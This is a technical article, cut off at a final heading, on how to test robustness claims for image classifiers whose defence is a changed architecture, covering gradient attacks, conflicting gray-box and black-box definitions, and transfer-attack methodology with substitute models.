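# Gray-box and black-box robustness claims for image classifiers defended by a changed architecture

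## Adversarial images and defences that change the network

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Most proposed defences either train the network on such images or clean up the picture before the network receives it. A smaller group changes the network itself by holding some neurons at zero, replacing the standard function between layers with an unusual one, or adding random noise to the weights. The designers of these networks often call them robust because attackers who know only part of the design (gray-box) or nothing about its internals (black-box) fail to fool them. How well these failed attacks support the claim depends on how the attacks work.

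### Scores, loss and the input gradient

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each picture is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The network turns these numbers into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss L(x, y) measures how far the network's output for picture x is from the correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is near zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls.

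Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each colour value in the picture instead. The result is the input gradient, written ∇ₓL, which has one entry per colour value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

In the notation that Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, use, x is the clean picture, x′ the altered one and ε the size of the alteration. An adversarial example for a correctly classified picture x is then any x′ that meets two conditions:

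‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and the network's label for x′ is not y.

The perturbation budget ε has meaning only with a stated norm, which is the way of measuring the difference between two images. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so an attacker may change every value in the picture by up to ε. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker limited to an L2 norm of ε may make small changes across the whole picture or larger changes to a few pixels.

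The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is L∞ with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, usually written 8/255 because most code rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1. An attacker can then change a colour value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, about 3% of the full range in either direction. On a photograph this looks like faint grain at most, perhaps visible as mottling on a clear sky when seen beside the original. The usual L2 budget for the same pictures is 0.5 on the 0–1 scale. Spread evenly, it changes each value by a little over two grey levels, so it is the weaker threat.

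### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole L∞ budget in one step. It raises every value whose gradient entry is positive by ε and lowers every value whose entry is negative by ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

A toy example has a picture with three values, (100, 150, 200), and a network with two classes, cat and dog. The cat score exceeds the dog score by 0.05 × 100 − 0.04 × 150 + 0.03 × 200 − 4.5 = 0.5, so the network classifies the picture as cat with probability 0.62. The loss rises when the first and third values fall and the second rises, so the signs of its gradient are (−, +, −). Changing each value by ε = 8 in these directions gives (92, 158, 192). The difference in scores becomes −0.46, and the network classifies the new picture as dog.

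With only three values, the weights had to be fairly large for this to work. A real picture has thousands of values, so the weights can be much smaller. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture shifts the difference in scores by only 0.001 per grey level. Changing every value by eight levels, each in the right direction, shifts the difference by about 25. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and typically shift it by less than 0.5. This is why a network can classify pictures with random noise correctly and still fail badly against a chosen perturbation of the same size.

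FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting point, and in a real network the gradient changes as the picture moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget and any value outside 0–255 back into that range. With α = 2, the toy picture moves to (98, 152, 198), then (96, 154, 196), then (94, 156, 194), where the label flips. A fourth step reaches the edge of the budget at (92, 158, 192). A fifth would give (90, 160, 190), which the projection returns to (92, 158, 192).

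Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to adversarial images. The 2020 edition of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard, lists an undefended model with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under attack at 8/255. The second figure is robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The attack is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists them as two versions of PGD with different losses; FAB, which aims at particular wrong classes; and Square Attack, which uses the model's outputs instead of gradients.

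### Three families of defence

Adversarial training puts attacked pictures into the training set. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, state it in the standard form, as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and δ is the perturbation. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the trainer chooses θ to minimize that maximum. Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly, so in practice trainers approximate it with a few steps of PGD. Gonçalves and colleagues use ten steps of size ε/4 at ε = 8/255, which adds ten gradient computations to each weight update.

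Approximating the inner maximum with less compute is risky. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained against plain FGSM kept 61.58% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255, it scored 84.89% on clean images but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

The second family, input transformation, leaves the classifier unchanged and processes the picture before classification, for instance by compressing it or by removing noise with a generative model (purification). This adds computation to every prediction instead of to training. Detectors, which try to flag and reject adversarial pictures, are often grouped with this family.

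Architecture modification is the third family, and the kinds of change vary a good deal:

- A fixed mask holds a chosen set of neurons at zero during training and use, as in defective convolutional networks.
- A new activation function replaces the usual ReLU, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero; k-winners-take-all, for example, keeps only the k largest values in a layer.
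- A new output code gives each class a string of bits in place of a single score, and the prediction is the class whose string lies closest to the network's output.
- Random weights receive fresh noise on every run, so the same picture gets slightly different scores each time.
- Approximate or analog arithmetic runs the network on circuits that make small errors in multiplication, which engineers first adopted to save power.
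- A built-in ensemble holds several sub-networks inside one model and combines their answers.

Defences from different families can be freely combined. Many that change the architecture also use adversarial training, and a tester has to know whether a given defence does, because a gain from the training can easily be mistaken for a gain from the architecture change.

### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

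The best current results are of this mixed kind. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, the newest of them from 2024. The top robust accuracy was 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of picture in a hundred classes), both at a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, it was 62.12% at the smaller budget of 4/255. The strongest listed defence therefore still misclassifies about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set under attack, including the pictures it gets wrong without any attack. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is also lower, at 93.6% compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

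All three leaders come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which starts with adversarially trained networks, freezes their weights and inserts a small operation before each activation function. The operation replaces internal values close to their training-set average with that average and leaves other values unchanged. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, so nearly all of the robustness came from adversarial training. The operation's gradient is zero wherever it replaces a value, which could weaken gradient-based attacks and make the network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack's gradient-free component offers some protection against this, but it would be better to test an attack built for this operation before crediting the whole gain to robustness.

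Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a higher figure, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, for a network trained without adversarial images. Its neurons are small rotating vectors that synchronise with their neighbours. Because the vectors start from random positions, they tested the network with a different version of AutoAttack, which averages gradients over 20 runs. Habibi and colleagues say that leaderboard figures are not a matched comparison, so 76.63% does not count as a new record.

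### Why designers change the network, and how they test it

A large part of the appeal of changing the architecture is that it could take less computation than adversarial training. Habibi and colleagues cite adversarial training runs with 300 million distinct training images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A changed architecture would need only ordinary training if it worked alone. An added module can take even less computation. Amini and colleagues need one pass over the training set to collect averages, plus a search for a good threshold. Gonçalves and colleagues list low overhead and compatibility with many networks among the aims of such plug-in modules.

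Such papers often report transfer tests, in which the attacker makes adversarial images on a substitute model and sends them to the defended one. There are good reasons to run these tests. Many designers argue that their network learns different features from an ordinary one, and if so, images that fool an ordinary network should fail against it. Real attackers often lack the weights. The test also takes little compute, since the same images can be used against every defence in the comparison. Some modifications include steps or random draws that make the network's own gradients hard to use, so testers turn to attacks that don't need them. Habibi and colleagues include images made on a ResNet-50, a common standard network, among their checks. But a ResNet-50 has no rotating neurons, so it differs from the target in the part being tested.

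When a limited attacker fails, the evaluator wants to know whether no adversarial image exists within the budget or the attacker did not find one. True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which *no* x′ within the budget is misclassified. An attack tries only some of the possible x′, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those test images, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

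The looseness can be large enough to reverse a conclusion, even when the attacker has full access. Gonçalves and colleagues tested one adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, alone and with added modules. Their own module, A3, rescales the network's channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern). The earlier modules CAS and CIFS suppress selected channels separately for each picture.

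| Robust accuracy, % | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added module | 56.96 | 49.12 | 47.51 | 44.28 |
| With CAS | 56.81 | 50.02 | 48.93 | 43.40 |
| With CIFS | 57.34 | 51.30 | 49.45 | 43.65 |
| With A3 | 62.43 | 58.66 | 57.01 | 47.28 |

All three modules appear to help when tested with 20 steps of PGD. Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS leave the network slightly less robust than it was without them, and the advantage of A3 shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.0. The AutoAttack results are not conclusive either, because AutoAttack is a fixed procedure that is not adapted to the particular defence.

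Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, found the problem in his own design. His output layer measures the distance from a picture's features to a typical point for each class. An early version computed those points only from the predictions of the ordinary output layer, and it appeared to resist attack. Wang found that this protection was an artefact: choosing a single top class had spoiled the gradients, and an attacker could build the attack on the ordinary output layer instead. He changed the design and now reports the lowest accuracy across several attacks, including a gradient-free one.

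An attacker can fail to find adversarial images for two separate reasons. Images made on a substitute model may not transfer because the substitute is too unlike the target. Even an attacker who has the target's weights may fail because the target's gradients don't help the search, a property known as gradient masking. A closer substitute fixes the first problem but may not fix the second, because a faithful copy of the modified architecture may also reproduce its unhelpful gradients.

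## Stating what the attacker knows

A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the attacker was well equipped, so a reader needs to know what the attacker had access to. Papers usually describe this with one of three labels. "White-box" is the clearest, and normally means that the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the defence. Authors use "gray-box" and "black-box" in contradictory ways.

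### Conflicting uses of "gray-box" and "black-box"

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, defended ImageNet classifiers by altering each picture before classification, such as by compressing it or rebuilding it from small patches of clean photographs. Their gray-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights but is unaware of the transformation. Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, placed an autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input) in front of the classifier. They call an attack gray-box when the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence.

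Definitions of a gray-box attacker differ. For defective convolutional networks, which hold a fixed random set of neurons at zero, the attacker knows the network's structure but not its weights. In some reviews of the field, the attacker has only the training data and doesn't know the architecture either. An open textbook from eCampusOntario applies the term to any partial knowledge of the dataset, its distribution or the system's settings. Papers in 2026 still used "grey-box" both for attacks generated on a copy of the target's architecture with new initial weights and for attacks generated on an undefended model.

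| Use of "gray-box" | The attacker has | The attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Architecture and weights | Awareness of the input transformation |
| Folz and colleagues | The classifier | The defence |
| Defective convolutional networks | The network's structure | The weights |
| Some reviews | Training data | Architecture and weights |
| eCampusOntario | Part of the data or settings | The rest |
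| Some 2026 papers | The architecture, with new initial weights | The target's weights |
| Other 2026 papers | An undefended model | The defence |

Guo and colleagues' attacker has the weights but does not know about the defence, whereas the attacker in the defective-network tests has no weights but may know everything about the defence. A network could stop one of these attackers but not the other, so the claim "robust to gray-box attacks" is not very informative unless the paper also states which attacker failed.

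Folz and colleagues describe a gray-box defence in which the defender lets the attacker compute gradients through an autoencoder and the classifier together, then removes the autoencoder and sends the resulting images to the classifier alone. The attacker therefore has detailed knowledge of a different system from the one that classifies the images.

"Black-box" is also ambiguous. In their first gray-box test, Guo and colleagues made adversarial images on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures and sent them, after transformation, to the same ResNet-50. In their black-box test, they again made the images on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures, but the target was a ResNet-50 trained on transformed pictures. The attacker therefore had the right architecture but the wrong weights, which would be gray-box under the definition used for defective convolutional networks. The paper that introduced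 PGD as a standard attack likewise listed attacks from "an independently trained copy of the network" as black-box.

For Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, an attack is black-box whenever the attacker has no direct access to the model's parameters. The attacker may still know a good deal about the architecture, the training data and the training process. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.)

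The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same three labels, according to Vassilev's slides on its taxonomy. SC Media's summary of an earlier edition says black-box attackers have little or no knowledge of the model, and "little" could easily include the architecture. NIST's entry for *query access*, which draws on the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it as the ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain predictions or generations. The definition doesn't specify how much each answer contains or how many queries the attacker may send, and both can decide whether an attack succeeds.

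### Separate items in place of labels

Two surveys break the labels into parts. Suya and colleagues went through 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them along four axes:

- whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final image;
- what the target returns, which may be only the predicted label, the scores of the top few classes, or all the scores;
- how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data;
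- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

They treat pretrained models as a further question, because downloading one can let the attacker benefit from data the attacker never had.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, sort what an attacker may know into four categories: model, data, training and defence. Within each category, they order the possibilities from more knowledge to less. For example, an attacker may know the exact architecture, or only a set of architectures that includes the right one. The attacker may have full awareness of the defence (the method and its parameters), partial awareness (the method without the parameters) or a list of candidate defences.

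For a defence that changes the architecture, a tester can combine the two schemes into seven items and state each of them separately:

- Base architecture: the exact network, a shortlist, or nothing.
- Modification: the complete rule (which layers, what change, how strong), the bare fact that there is one, or nothing.
- Random mask or key: whether the attacker has it, and whether the designer draws it once, draws it separately for each copy of the model, or redraws it at every run.
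- Weights: the target's own, or none.
- Training data and procedure: the same pictures, other pictures of the same kind, or unrelated ones, together with the loss, the optimiser and any adversarial training.
- Answers: none, labels, top scores, or all scores.
- Number of queries: the limit per test picture, plus any queries that the attacker spends on training a substitute.

A usable statement takes two or three sentences, for example: "The attacker has the CIFAR-10 training set and the complete masking rule, and uses them to train networks. The attacker does not have the target's mask or weights. The attacker may send up to 1,000 queries per test image, and the target returns only a label."

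This is longer than "gray-box", but another tester could repeat the test from it.

The training procedure is worth listing because Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that most of the transfer attacks they studied used the target's training procedure to build substitutes but never listed it as an assumption. They also found signs that access to the target's training data matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, one transfer attack that used other data caused 47% of pictures to be misclassified, while another that used the target's training data averaged 93% over five undefended networks. They consider the 47% figure unreliable because that attack had a custom-built target, so the gap is suggestive at most.

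There is firmer evidence that an attack's success depends on what the model returns for each query. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The best attack that saw only labels succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that saw every score succeeded almost always. Stating only that "the attacker had query access" would not distinguish between these two kinds of attack.

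### When the architecture is the defence

Neither survey quite fits this subject. The table by Suya and colleagues has no axis for the target's architecture or defence, so an attacker who copies the modification into a substitute can fall in the same cell as one who does not know about it, if both have the same data and queries.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum have a category for the defence, but they treat it as separate from the model. In their notation the defender runs Classify(M, x), where M is the trained network and Classify applies any defence that operates when an image is classified. This suits a defence like that of Guo and colleagues, which transforms the image before it reaches the network. If the defence is a changed activation function or a set of neurons fixed at zero, it is part of M, and saying that the attacker "knows the architecture" might or might not mean that the attacker knows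 the defence.

A fixed random mask could reasonably be classed as part of the architecture, because it determines which neurons take part in the computation. It could also be classed as a parameter of the defence, because the method holds a random half of the chosen neurons at zero and the mask records which half. Or it could be classed as part of the weights, because the saved model file has to contain it. So among papers that grant the attacker "the architecture but not the weights", one attacker may have the mask, another only the rule that generated it, and a third neither.

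The same problem already arises with adversarial training. Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply their scheme to the attacks in the PGD paper, where adversarial training is the defence. For the basic white-box attack, their summary table lists no information about the defence, but their worked description of the same attack includes full awareness of it. Either entry is defensible, because an attacker who has the weights has the result of the training even without being told how the network was trained.

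Fenaux and Kerschbaum more usefully distinguish between two of the attacks that the PGD paper called black-box. One used an independently trained copy of the defended network as a substitute, and the other used a network with the same architecture trained only on natural images. Their table lists the same knowledge of the model, data and training for both attackers, but full awareness of the defence for the first and none for the second. A tester of a modified architecture needs this distinction too. The counterpart of the independent copy is a matched substitute, a network that has the target's modification but its own trained weights.

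Tests of this kind are apparently rare in the attack literature. Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 attack papers from 2022 onwards, and none used information about a defence. A designer who picks attacks from recent papers and runs them as published will therefore mostly use attacks that ignore the modification.

An attacker who suspects a defence but lacks its details can prepare for several possibilities, for instance by training substitutes with different modifications and looking for images that fool all of them. Guo and colleagues' gray-box attacker is unaware of the defence and so has no reason to do this. This attacker is much weaker and seems an odd one to assume once the designer has published the defence.

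### One masked network at five levels of knowledge

Suppose a designer takes a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and holds a random half of the neurons in its early layers at zero. The designer draws this mask once, before training, and keeps it secret. Every attacker has an L∞ perturbation budget of ε = 8/255. Each attacker in the table has everything the attackers in earlier rows have, plus one addition.

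| What the attacker has | Likely label | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The training pictures | Black-box | Transfer from undefended networks of several architectures |
| Plus 1,000 label-only queries per picture | Black-box | A label-only query attack that starts from the transferred images |
| Plus the base network (ResNet-18), but no word of the mask | Gray-box | The same attacks, with undefended ResNet-18s as substitutes |
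| Plus the masking rule, but not the mask or the weights | Gray-box | The same attacks, with matched substitutes |
| Plus the mask and the weights | White-box | An adaptive gradient attack on the target itself |

An attacker who has only the training images has to prepare the attack offline. To simulate this, the tester trains or downloads some ordinary networks, makes adversarial images on them and sends each image to the masked network once. If the masked network classifies most of them correctly, this is most likely because it differs from the ordinary networks, as its designer intended.

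An attacker who can query the model can use its answers to adjust the attack. Testers often run a query attack from scratch and report the result next to the transfer result, as if the two came from separate attackers. A real attacker would combine the methods. Suya and colleagues measured how much this can help when attackers have four substitute models and can see all the scores. Square Attack, the gradient-free attack that is also part of AutoAttack, made no use of the substitutes and needed 2,317 queries on average. A published attack that drew its search directions from the substitutes needed 1,242 and succeeded on 97.7% of pictures. Suya and colleagues tried the transferred images first and ran Square Attack on the pictures that were left. This succeeded on every picture, with an average of 117 queries.

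The attacker knows that the target is a ResNet-18 but not that half of its early neurons are missing. Many papers would call this test gray-box because the attacker "knows the architecture", but every substitute model still lacks the architectural change being tested.

A tester who knows the masking rule can train several ResNet-18s, each with a fresh mask that follows the rule, and look for images that fool all of them. Papers would also call this attack gray-box, although it is a far more demanding test of the modification than an attack made without knowing the rule.

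An attacker may not need to guess the secret mask to fool the network. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 neurons has 65,536 neurons, and nobody will guess which half of them the designer switched off. But a network with a different mask has learned the same task from the same pictures, so an image that fools ten such networks may well fool an eleventh. In this respect the mask differs from an encryption key, where an almost-correct guess is normally worthless. Only the test with matched substitutes can measure how likely the image is to fool the defended network, because that likelihood can't be inferred from the number of possible masks.

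An attacker who knows one item may also be able to work out another. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron has its own weights, the loss gives no gradient to the weights into or out of a neuron that is always zero. If training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, these weights shrink towards zero, and an attacker who stole the weights could probably read the mask from them. The mask is harder to recover from convolutional layers, because neurons at different positions share their weights, but the attacker could still try to fit a mask with which the network classifies the training pictures well. A claim that the attacker "has the weights but not the mask" therefore needs some argument that the mask cannot be recovered.

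An attacker who has the mask and the weights can compute gradients on the target itself. If the network draws a new mask at every run, there is no single mask to steal, and full knowledge means knowing how the network draws its masks. The attacker can then average gradients over many draws, as Habibi and colleagues did over 20 runs of their randomly initialised network.

### The best possible attack and the attack actually run

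Each attacker in the table knows at least as much as the ones before, so the best possible attack at each level is at least as hard for the defence to withstand as the best attack at the previous level. The particular attacks that a tester runs may not follow this order.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum define when one body of knowledge includes, or dominates, another. Roughly, information K′ dominates information K if an efficient procedure can compute K from K′. The complete model dominates scores because an attacker can use it to compute the scores for any picture, and scores dominate labels because the label is the class with the highest score. An exact architecture also dominates a list of candidates that includes it. Architecture and scores are not comparable, because an attacker cannot work out either one from the other.

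Now fix the test pictures, the norm, ε, the goal, the computing time and the number of queries. Let A(K) be the set of all attacks that someone with information K can carry out within those limits, and let s(a) be the share of test pictures that attack a causes the target to misclassify. The best possible attack achieves

S(K) = max of s(a) over all a in A(K).

If K′ dominates K, an attacker with K′ can compute K, ignore everything else and run any attack in A(K). So A(K) is contained in A(K′), and therefore S(K) ≤ S(K′). In other words, extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker who is free to ignore it. (This assumes that computing K from K′ costs little enough to fit within the limits.)

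None of this applies when neither attacker knows everything the other does. One may know the weights but not the defence, as in Guo and colleagues' test, and the other the defence but not the weights, as in the defective-network test. Either kind of knowledge could be more useful against a given network.

The limits also have to be the same. Among the results that Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected for an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, an attack using only predicted labels caused 99.4% misclassification, one using scores 98.0%, and one using the weights 97.1%. These figures don't show that knowing more makes an attack weaker. They can't be ranked, because the first attack had an L2 budget, the second a limit on the number of changed pixels, and the third an L∞ budget. All three figures also include the roughly 24% of images that such a network misclassifies without any attack.

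Even with the limits fixed, a tester measures only s(a) for some chosen attack a, and this may be far below S(K). Fenaux and Kerschbaum give an example with two white-box attacks, which they consider directly comparable, on the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network misclassified 15.1% of clean pictures. One attack raised this to 21.3% and the other to 47.0%. A tester who ran only the weaker attack would have reported a robust accuracy of nearly 79%, when the true figure is at most 53%.

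If two attacks with the same knowledge can differ this much, a poor attack with more knowledge can easily do worse than a good one with less. For example, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a setting in which the target returns the top label and its score, and ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. Their version clearly beat the existing attack for that setting, but an attack that used only the label did better than theirs over most of the range. The score was still useful in principle, but nobody had yet found a good way to use it.

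A changed architecture can mask gradients and make a white-box attack do worse than a label-only attack, which doesn't need the target's gradients. An attacker with the weights could run the label-only attack too, but in such cases the tester counted only the gradient-based attack as white-box.

A tester can avoid this mistake by counting every image that fools the model under a less informed attack as a success for the better-informed attacker too. Suppose the model classifies 100 images correctly, a white-box PGD attack fools it on 30 of them, and a label-only attack fools it on 40, with 20 images in common. Together the attacks fool it on 50 images. An attacker who has the weights can also obtain labels and run both attacks, so robust accuracy against that attacker is at most 50%, and the 70% measured with PGD alone is too high. This assumes the attacker has time for both attacks, as someone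 with a private copy of the model usually does.

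## Testing with attacks made on substitute models

A transfer attack, which creates adversarial images on a substitute model and sends them to the target, is easy to run badly. With the wrong substitute, the attack will probably fail against any sufficiently unusual network, even one that isn't robust.

### The procedure

What the attacker knows decides which substitutes the tester may use. The test then runs as follows.

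1. Train or download the substitute models, and check that they classify clean test pictures about as well as the target does.
2. Fix the test pictures, the norm and ε.
3. Run a gradient attack such as PGD on the substitutes. Round the results to whole pixel values, as an image file would, and check that they are still within the budget.
4. Record how many of the images fool the substitutes.
5. Send every image to the target, including those that did not fool the substitutes, and record each label.

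Published tests often leave out step 4. The tester has the substitutes' weights, so an attack that fails on the substitutes has failed as a white-box attack, and its failure on the target gives no information about transfer.

If the tester tries several attacks, how to count successes also depends on how many altered versions of each picture the attacker can send. An attacker who can send only one has to choose an attack in advance, so each attack needs its own score. An attacker who can send five succeeds if any of them fools the target.

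### Why images transfer

Two networks that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar patterns, so an altered picture that misleads one often misleads the other. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, list ten theories of why attacks transfer in this way. One explanation is similar gradients and a smooth loss, and another is overlap between the regions of adversarial images around each picture. A third is that networks pick up faint patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. The experiments behind five of the ten theories included no defended target, so the theories are a weak basis for predicting what happens when someone changes the architecture.

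A linear classifier with four inputs is enough to show the mechanism. Let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. The label flips when the margin falls below zero. The target's margin changes by w · δ when the attacker adds δ to the picture, with

w = (3, −2, 1, 1), a starting margin of 0.5, and ε = 0.1 in L∞.

The attacker doesn't know w, and computes the perturbation from the weights v of a substitute: δ = −ε · sign(v).

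Suppose v has the same signs as w. Then δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), and the margin changes by −0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.7. It ends at −0.2, so the label flips.

Now suppose the signs of v are (+, −, −, −). Then δ = (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the margin changes by −0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.3. It ends at 0.2, so the attack fails.

The target is the same in both cases, and so is the adversarial image that exists within its budget. Only the attacker's directions differ. In general the margin falls by

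ε (‖w‖₁ − 2D),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights (7 here) and D is the sum of |wᵢ| over the inputs where the substitute has the wrong sign. The label flips only if D is less than 1. A single wrong sign on the third input brings the margin exactly to zero, while a single wrong sign on the first input leaves it at 0.4.

An attack can therefore fail even when the substitute's gradient is similar overall to the target's. A substitute with weights (3, −2, −0.1, −0.1) has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the target, where 1 means the same direction, but its attack fails.

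### How a changed architecture can block transfer

Suppose the undefended network has weights (3, −2, −1, −1) and a designer changes them to (3, −2, 1, 1). The margin is 0.5 before and after the change. Attack images made on the undefended network lower its margin by 0.7 and fool it. The same images lower the modified network's margin by only 0.3, so the modification appears to have stopped the attack. But the modified network's margin can still fall by as much as 0.7, so an attacker who found better directions would succeed.

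Another modification halves the weights to (1.5, −1, −0.5, −0.5) and keeps the margin at 0.5. The same images lower the margin by 0.35, which is not enough to fool the network. No other image within the budget can fool it either, because 0.35 is the largest possible reduction. This network is therefore robust for this picture, even though the transfer attack came closer to fooling it than to fooling the network that is not robust.

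A tester who uses only undefended substitutes sees a failed attack in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs a substitute changed in the same way as the target.

The linear example leaves out gradient masking, which a matched substitute may copy along with the modification.

### Undefended and matched substitutes

Each matched substitute needs new initial weights and new values for anything the designer keeps secret, such as a mask. It should be trained the same way as the target, including any adversarial training.

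It helps to train several substitute models and hold one back. The tester makes attack images on the others and sends them to both the held-out model and the target. The held-out model is a control, since the tester knows it follows the rule.

| Fools the substitutes it was made on | Fools the held-out network | Fools the target | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The modification gives little protection against this attacker |
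| Yes | Yes | No | The target differs in something the tester did not copy |
| Yes | No | No | Networks of this kind share few adversarial images, at least for this attack |
| No | No | No | The networks are robust, or their gradients mislead the attack |

Only the first row settles much. The last two rows call for an attack on the target itself, with its weights.

The tester should also run the same attack from undefended substitutes, with the same base network and number of substitutes. If substitutes with the target's modification fool it much more often, the modification blocked transfer from ordinary networks without removing the target's adversarial images. If both kinds fool the target equally often, the modification probably made little difference to which images fool it.

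The second result would be unsurprising for some designs. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) argue that swapping the activation function should not protect a network from black-box attacks if its behaviour on clean images stays almost the same. They allow an exception for changes that fundamentally alter how the network processes an image. Their tests of k-winners-take-all fit the argument, but a designer could reasonably claim the exception for another modification. Testing with matched substitutes is one way to check that claim.

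### One substitute or several

To find one image that fools several substitutes, an ensemble attack usually maximizes a weighted sum of their losses,

a₁L(f₁(x′), y) + a₂L(f₂(x′), y) + … + aₖL(fₖ(x′), y),

where f₁ to fₖ are the substitutes and the weights a₁ to aₖ add up to one.

In the linear example, three substitutes might have weights (2, −1, −1, 2), (2, −2, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2, 2). Each has one wrong sign, and an attack made on any one of them does not flip the target's label. Their average, (1, −1.33, 1, 1), has all four signs right, so an attack made on it lowers the target's margin by the full 0.7.

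Averaging works here because the substitutes have errors on different inputs. If all three had the wrong sign on the third and fourth inputs, the average would too. Ten undefended networks may well share such errors about a modified target, because none of them contains the modification. An ensemble of undefended networks is therefore a better stand-in for an attacker who doesn't know the defence, but still a poor one for an attacker who does.

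Training ten matched substitutes takes ten training runs. Two published attacks need less training because they derive varied models from a single substitute. The ghost networks attack (GHOST) randomly disturbs the substitute's internal connections at each step of the attack. Large geometric vicinity (LGV) continues training the substitute at a high learning rate and saves its weights at intervals, 40 sets by default.

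### The attack's loss, stopping point and steps

A good white-box attack may transfer badly. Some attacks, of which Carlini–Wagner (C&W) is the best known, search for the smallest change that fools the substitute. If the substitute in the linear example has the target's exact weights but a margin of 0.3 on this picture, an attack that stops as soon as the substitute's label flips lowers both margins by just over 0.3. The target still has a margin of nearly 0.2, so the attack fails on it because it stopped too early, even though it changed the picture in exactly the right direction.

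The effect is large in practice. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in the preprint of *Beware the Black-Box*, attacked an undefended network on CIFAR-10 with images from a substitute trained on the same pictures. The substitute was the same for every attack:

| Attack on the substitute | Images the undefended target still classified correctly, % |
|---|---|
| Momentum attack (MIM) | 38.4 |
| FGSM | 44.3 |
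| PGD | 45.5 |
| C&W | 92.3 |

A designer who reported only the C&W result could have presented an undefended network as 92% robust. FGSM also did slightly better than PGD, although PGD is much stronger when the attacker has the weights. A common explanation is that PGD's many precise steps fit the image to quirks of the substitute model.

The momentum attack, also known as MI-FGSM, reduces this problem by following a running total of past gradients:

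gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁, then xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

The result must still stay within ε. With μ = 1, a common setting, all earlier gradients count equally, so a direction that appears at only one step has little influence. Other transfer attacks randomly resize the image before computing each gradient (DI-FGSM) or blur the gradient (TI-FGSM) for much the same purpose.

For a modified architecture, the tester should run several of these methods on the same substitutes. A loss that compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class is worth including alongside cross-entropy, because the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes when a substitute is very confident.

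### Original labels or the target's labels

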